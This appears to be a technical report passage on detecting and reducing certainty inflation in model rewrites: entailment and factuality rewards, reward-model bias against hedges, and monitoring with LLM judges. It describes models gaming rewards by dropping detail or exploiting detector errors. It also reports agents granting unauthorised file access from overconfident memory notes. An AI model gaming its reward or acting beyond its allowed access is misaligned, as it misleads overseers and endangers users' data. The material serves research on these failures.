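Like the one-sided penalty, an entailment reward should penalize a summary that claims more than its source but not one that claims less. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained an early system with this reward in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*. They adjusted the entailment score for length and alternated it with rewards for overlap with human-written summaries, so the model could not succeed on entailment alone.

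In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of the side effects. They trained models to summarise BBC news stories in one sentence. The reward was the log-probability that the story entailed the summary, combined with a penalty for drifting from the original summariser. The penalty discourages odd outputs that score well on the entailment model but don't resemble a normal summary.

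The table compares two strengths of anchor with ordinary training and with training on filtered data. To filter the data, the researchers removed every example summary that the entailment model rejected. People judged whether the story supported each summary and whether the summary contained the important information.

| Training | Entailed, according to the model | Supported, according to people | Important information | Words | Words also in the story |
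|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Entailment reward, strong anchor | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Entailment reward, weak anchor | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The weakly anchored model wrote summaries that were 18% shorter and took slightly more of their words from the story. But it rarely copied long phrases, and people rated its summaries as more informative. The human raters were much stricter than the entailment model, but their figure rose almost as much, by 29 points compared with 31. This suggests that most of the improvement was real and didn't come from the summariser exploiting the entailment model's errors.

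These results came from a model with 11 billion parameters. A version with 220 million parameters, trained with the strong anchor setting, learned the shortcut and wrote summaries about half as long as the references.

Even the large model made many of its gains by giving less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27, the model had left out a detail, as when two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people who "have been arrested". In 13, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer. Neither change overstates the source, but a summariser could also earn this reward by dropping a caveat, because the remaining claim may still follow from the story.

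Rewarding factual accuracy also encourages models to leave things out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained models to answer questions at length and checked each claim against search results. Rewarding only the share of correct claims led to shorter and less detailed answers, since an answer with one correct claim scores as well as an answer with fifty. Rewarding detail was not enough to solve the problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

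Their final reward has three parts:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

F is the number of correct claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each extra fact add less to the reward than the one before, and B penalises irrelevant facts. With this reward, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and answers contained 23% more correct facts.

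*ClaimDiff-RL* found a similar pattern in captioning. When its judge gave each caption only one overall score, training reduced false claims but also made captions much shorter and caused them to omit more facts. Counting errors separately made the trade-off adjustable but did not remove it. With all errors weighted equally, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Weighting severe errors more heavily cut false claims to 1.32 but raised missing facts to 0.92. A developer who increased λ in a certainty reward should expect a similar trade-off.

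None of these studies measured whether the trained models kept the source's hedges. An entailment reward cannot correct errors that its entailment model misses, and such models have handled hedges poorly. In one of Roit and colleagues' examples, the later summary of a battle made a weaker claim than the earlier one but dropped "officials say", and the entailment model classified it as entailed.

### Rewards that mark down hedges

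A penalty on inflation may have to counteract a reward that already encourages it. Developers commonly train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the chatbot will learn to avoid hedging.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities and found that it favoured plain responses over both emphatic and hedged ones. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average. Responses with phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and those with hedges, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86.

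The human choices used to train such models were much less lopsided. In this model's training data, which included comparisons of summaries, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Errors may explain part of even this small gap, because hedged answers are probably wrong more often than unhedged ones.

Later experiments kept the answer the same and changed only how confident it sounded. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to responses and found that reward models favoured high ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and several of the best recent ones. When "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred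 a plain wrong answer to a hedged one.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. They compared a model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers to find a direction associated with hedging. They removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the models generally preferred plain answers when they could identify the correct answer and hedged answers when they could not.

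Scoring a text by its estimated quality as an answer is sensible for question answering but not for rewriting, where the text should match its source. If a source says that walking "may" prevent falls, the rewrite should keep the hedge, even if the reward model assigns a high probability to the claim that walking prevents them. A reward model without any bias against hedges could therefore still encourage inflated claims.

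The size of this pressure determines how large λ must be. In the table of walking rewrites, dropping the hedge raises quality by 0.1 and δ by 0.3, so inflating the claim increases the reward unless λ is greater than about 0.33. If a saturated classifier's score shifted by only 0.01, λ would have to exceed 10. With λ that large, ordinary errors in the detector would outweigh the quality score.

### Does preference training cause inflation in rewriting?

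Training on human preferences might make models more likely to drop a source's hedges, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after such training. The earlier versions used more hedges than phrases of certainty, and the later ones did the reverse. But commercial versions of a model can differ in more than one stage of training, so preference training may not explain the change. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that seldom adds "I think" to its own answers may still keep a "may" that is already in a source text.

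Belem and colleagues measured inflation in rewriting, but they tested only models already trained to follow instructions, so their results don't show at which stage the tendency appeared. Llama 3.3 also tended to weaken radiology sentences, which doesn't fit well with a preference for firm wording. Imitating news writing and shortening sentences could explain much of the inflation, even if a reward model didn't contribute to it.

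A researcher could test this directly with fairly few resources. Some developers of open models release a copy from each stage of training. The researcher could have every copy paraphrase the same hedged sentences, then check whether the balance of inflation and deflation changes after preference training. To isolate the cause, the researcher could repeat preference training with a corrected reward model like the one from Fein and colleagues.

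### Filtering, selecting and rewriting examples

A developer can also use a detector without rewarding a model for its score. The simplest method is to remove overstated examples from the training data. When Roit and colleagues tried this, they discarded 40% of the examples. The summaries stayed about the same length, but the share that people judged to be supported rose by only four points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also tried labelling each training example as entailed or not and then asking the trained model for entailed summaries. This worked slightly less well than filtering, as measured by the entailment model.

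Another option is to generate several candidates and keep the best. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the most accurate as a training example. For a different training method, they paired better and worse answers whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without this rule the model would have learned to be brief instead of accurate. Pairs for teaching a model to preserve a source's level of certainty would similarly need to match in length, coverage and the amount of copied text.

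Selection can also favor bad outputs that the detector mistakenly scores highly. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being a bad output that the detector scores perfectly, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning can make the model produce such outputs more often, while selecting from a fixed model's outputs does not.

Compute is another reason to start with selection. *ClaimDiff-RL* used 10,000 images and sampled eight captions for each. A certainty reward at that scale would require 80,000 comparisons per pass through the data, or 160,000 calls to Belem and colleagues' judge, which reads every pair in both orders. The classifiers need less compute than the judge, but they saturate.

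Supervised rewriting gives the model corrected examples to imitate. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used it for question answering in a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, an entailment model estimates how many of the other answers do not contradict it. This share is the model's confidence.
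3. A fixed table converts the confidence into a phrase. For example, anything above 0.4 and up to 0.55 becomes "possible", and anything above 0.9 becomes "certain".
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model learns from the hedged answers.

Eikema and colleagues measured how closely each model's wording matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Three models improved from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points for the model they tested most widely.

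This method matches hedges to the model's confidence rather than to a source, which could be harmful in rewriting. If a model paraphrases "walking may prevent falls" ten times and drops the "may" every time, the paraphrases all agree, so the method would label the claim "certain" and train the model to overstate it even more.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in two steps. They first use reinforcement learning to make a model's numerical confidence match the consistency of its answers. A second model then turns the numbers into hedges that suit the text. They separate the steps partly because reinforcement learning tends to make outputs uniform, and the usual scores don't penalise repeating the same hedge. A reward based on δ would have this weakness too, since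 a model could replace every hedge in a document with "possibly" and lose little reward as long as the overall level of certainty stayed about right.

A developer could adapt supervised rewriting to match the source's level of certainty. A pairwise judge would pick out paraphrases that were more or less certain than the source, another model would restore the original level, and the judge would check the result before it entered the training set. Restoring the level looks feasible, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made similar small edits for Belem and colleagues' control sets. The trained model would still learn some of the judge's mistakes, but people could inspect a sample of the corrected pairs before training began. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, outputs that exploit a detector appear only after training starts.

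## Using a detector to monitor output

A publisher that uses a language model to write plain-language summaries of scientific papers could run a detector on the summaries to catch each overstated sentence before readers see it. The publisher could also use the detector to estimate what share of sentences overstate their sources and whether that share is growing. A detector that is too unreliable for the first use can still be good enough for the second, because the publisher can estimate how many mistakes it makes and correct the estimated share without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

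### Flagging single sentences

In control tests, Belem and colleagues' pairwise judge found 91 of 100 increases in certainty and wrongly reported an increase in 9 of 100 unchanged pairs. The table applies these error rates to 10,000 rewritten sentences, each either inflated or unchanged.

| | 20% inflated | 5% inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated sentences | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 1,820 | 455 |
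| False alarms | 720 | 855 |
| All flags | 2,540 | 1,310 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 35% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. As with exaggerated press releases, its flags are right less often when real cases are rarer.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect on three datasets. In two of them most cases were genuine, and the detector's precision was 1.00 and 0.91. In the third, where 10.5% of cases were genuine, precision was 0.18. A developer who had tested the detector only on the other two would have expected about 0.96.

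Flags can save an editor work even if only 35% of them are correct. The editor would read 1,310 sentences instead of 10,000 and find 455 of the 500 inflated ones. Automatically rejecting every flagged sentence would be much worse, because it would discard 855 faithful sentences along with the 455 inflated ones. Flagging whole summaries is even harder, because a faithful ten-sentence summary has a 61% chance of at least one false alarm if the judge's errors are independent.

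Requiring two judges to agree would help if their errors were independent. Both would then misjudge the same unchanged sentence less than 1% of the time, and the share of correct flags in the second column would rise from 35% to 84%. But judges tend to share weaknesses. For example, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory answers on many of the pairs that had been difficult for Belem and colleagues' judge.

### Correcting a measured rate

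In the first column the judge flags 25.4% of sentences, although only 20% are inflated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting such figures with a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.254 − 0.09) ÷ (0.91 − 0.09) = 0.20, or 20%. In the second column, the judge flags 13.1%, and the formula gives 5%. The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise even if every sentence were faithful. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between the rates at which the judge flags inflated and unchanged sentences. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other figures.

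The formula assumes that no sentences became less certain. The judge flagged none of 100 weakened pairs, so if 10% of the publisher's sentences were weakened, it would flag 24.5% of all the sentences and the formula would give 19% instead of 20%.

A larger source of error is that each error rate was estimated from only 100 labelled pairs. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for this, and for the first column it runs from 13% to 25%. The publisher can narrow it only by labelling more pairs, not by checking more sentences. Because most sentences are unchanged, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate, so Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget would assign about three unchanged pairs for every inflated one.

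The publisher could also skip the judge and have people label a random sample of sentences. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, using the labels to calibrate a judge this accurate gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling only if the true share of inflated sentences is between about 14% and 86%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat direct labelling there.

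### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction still works if inflation becomes more or less common, provided the judge's error rates are the same on real outputs as on the labelled pairs. That is doubtful for the control sets, because real rewrites change far more words than the control edits and may strengthen the claim only slightly.

Suppose the true rate is still 20%. If the judge finds only 60% of real increases, it will flag 19.2% of sentences and the formula will give 12%. If the extra rewording instead raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, the judge will flag 34.2% and the formula will give 31%. If both happen, the errors will partly cancel and the formula will give 23%, which is close to the true rate only by chance.

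The control tests also used a simpler answer scale, without the final version's "slightly" options. Adding the "slightly" options may lead the judge to report small differences that it would otherwise call ties, which would raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The 91% and 9% figures therefore illustrate how the correction works, but the publisher should measure its own judge's error rates on its own summaries.

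### The noise floor

A measured rate close to the false-alarm rate is little help in estimating how much inflation there is. The table shows how often Belem and colleagues' judge reported increases when four models paraphrased radiology sentences, and the corrected rates for two possible false-alarm rates. The control tests are too small to rule out either false-alarm rate.

| Model | Increases reported | Corrected, 9% false alarms | Corrected, 5% false alarms |
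|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.8% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.8% | 1% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 nano's true rate could be about three times GPT-5.4 mini's or about fifteen times, depending on the false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate may also be different for radiology, because the control pairs were scientific findings. When a modified version of the judge checked whole radiology reports, it flagged increases in only 1.4% to 3.3% of sentences, which would be very unlikely if it raised false alarms on 9% of unchanged sentences. Applying the correction with the 9% figure would give a negative rate, which is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong.

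Tracking changes over time is easier. If the detector's error rates stay constant, a 5-point rise in the true rate increases the flagged share by 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 points. With 1,000 sentences a week, chance alone would produce a difference that large between two weeks only about 4% of the time.

### Comparing models and languages

If a judge makes more errors on one model's outputs than on another's, correcting both with the same error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a J of 0.09,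 compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Another method, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust the result, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

A certainty judge could have the same problem if one model imitates journalism and another stays close to the source's wording. The publisher should therefore label some outputs from every model it compares. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

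Judges may also favour models from their own family. Belem and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4 mini, put the distortion rate of GPT-5.4 nano's news rewrites 30.5 points below Claude Haiku's. Their trained certainty classifier, unrelated to either model, put the gap at 10.1 points. Both methods rated nano's rewrites as less distorted, so family bias doesn't seem to explain why nano did better. It could explain part of the judge's larger gap, but the classifier also misses many increases in certainty, which could make its gap too small. A second judge from another developer would help separate these explanations.

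Performance can fall sharply in other languages. Sheth and colleagues had Qwen3-235B judge directly whether news summaries were faithful to their sources. Its balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing, ranged from 77.9% in Spanish to 54.7% in Amharic. In Amharic, J was therefore about 0.09, so the correction would multiply any error in the flagged rate by more than ten. The model was judging faithfulness in general, and certainty could be easier or harder to judge.

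### Checking before the source disappears

A check just before publication has to compare the text with the original source, because an agent may already have dropped a hedge in its notes. In systems that keep only the notes, the check has to run when the agent writes them.

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* studies memory products such as mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into short facts that an AI agent can look up later. In one test, a user complained about a broken coffee machine and mentioned in passing that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." In the scenario, Alice had only the lowest level of access, but agents that controlled access relied on such records and approved her requests for files that only administrators or editors should see.

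Both products turned all five versions of the remark into plain facts, while a store that saved the user's exact words did not. The five versions were casual and unverified but contained no hedge such as "probably", so this is better evidence of lost attribution than of lost hedges. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, was more direct. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact in 12 attempts, but it turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts and dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims.

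Kwon also gave five models the false claim in different wordings and measured how often they granted Alice access she shouldn't have had. The highest rate, 81%, depends on the mix of requests in the test.

| Wording of the stored claim | Wrongly granted, range across models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same claim, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% |
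| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

A detector that counts "reportedly" as a preserved hedge would accept the fourth wording, but most of the models acted on that wording as readily as on a plain fact. A monitor for an agent's memory should therefore test both how certain a note sounds and what the agent does with it.

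Even a perfect comparison with the source would miss some errors. In another test, Alice was an administrator when the user mentioned it, but she lost the role in a later conversation that the memory never recorded. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A faithful record of the user's remark could therefore still mislead the agent later.

Kwon tried several remedies. Adding an "unverified" label to mem0's records lowered the rate of wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Telling the storage model to preserve hedges and attributions worked better. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that users had made confidently. Letting the agent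 check an authoritative directory worked best, and the three models tested then made no wrong grants. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

An embedding model's similarity score would be a poor way to check stored notes, because it barely changes when a hedge is added or removed. In *Manufactured Confidence*, an equally confident paraphrase of "Alice's clearance is admin" scored 0.90 for similarity to the original, and versions with "probably", "might" and "reportedly" scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.92. A monitor that accepted any note scoring at least 0.90 would therefore miss the loss of these hedges. The embeddings do contain information about hedging, since a simple classifier trained on them separated hedged from confident versions perfectly, even for names it had not seen in training. But the sentences followed a few templates, and ordinary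 text would be harder.

### When the judge or its inputs change

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change its error rates even if the prompt and threshold stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scores proposals. As a result, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% moved out of it, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Comparing average scores could miss this failure, so the operator should also check that the new judge still separates cases that people rate differently.

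Providers sometimes update models without notice. If the flagged share suddenly rises, the publisher needs to know whether the summaries or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labelled examples that the judge scores repeatedly. A change in the summarising model can't affect these examples, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed.

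An anchor set can't detect every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people can fall without any change to the judge, because the cases have changed. If the publisher began summarising economics papers, a judge tested on medicine might do worse while its anchor scores stayed the same. The publisher would discover this only by labelling new outputs. Rewriting the judge's prompt to fix the new errors can also break cases it used to handle well, so the publisher should rerun the old examples after every revision.

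*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a team monitors an LLM judge that decides whether to show users an explanation of a recommendation, revise it or drop it. Each week, people label about 300 explanations from all three groups, with extra attention to newer items. The team measures how well the judge and each human rater agree with the raters' majority label. If the judge's agreement falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, the team revises the judge's instructions. Someone reviews the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

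The weekly sample has to include outputs that the judge accepted, because reviewing only the flagged ones would never reveal the inflation it missed. The publisher could also use such a sample to estimate the rate of inflation without the control sets. If 20% of sentences are inflated, the rate would be about 72% among flagged sentences and 2.4% among unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the output gives 0.254 × 72% + 0.746 × 2.4% ≈ 20%. If people correctly label 150 sentences from each group, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for 300 sentences chosen at random from all the output.

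Reliable labels for certainty require several people per pair. Belem and colleagues paid each participant $4, and at that price, labelling 300 pairs as thoroughly as they did would cost about $650 in participant fees.

Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth, for example when testing a smaller classifier, would be cheaper but can be very misleading when real cases are rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated a medical model that detects 95% of disease cases and tested it against imperfect labels. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels wrongly marked more than 5% of healthy patients as ill, every estimate of the model's detection rate was below 95%. Healthy patients made up a large share of those labelled ill, and when the model correctly classed them as healthy, it appeared to have missed cases.

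The number of calls to the judge depends on the purpose. To flag individual sentences, the publisher has to check every one, with two calls per pair if the judge reads the texts in both orders. To estimate a rate, it can check a random sample of 2,000 sentences, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points whether it publishes 10,000 sentences or 10 million. It could use some of the calls it saves to run a more thorough judge. In Sheth and colleagues' tests, scoring each group of questions in a separate call, rather than all groups in one call, raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 81.0% on one dataset and from 77.4% to 78.6% on another.
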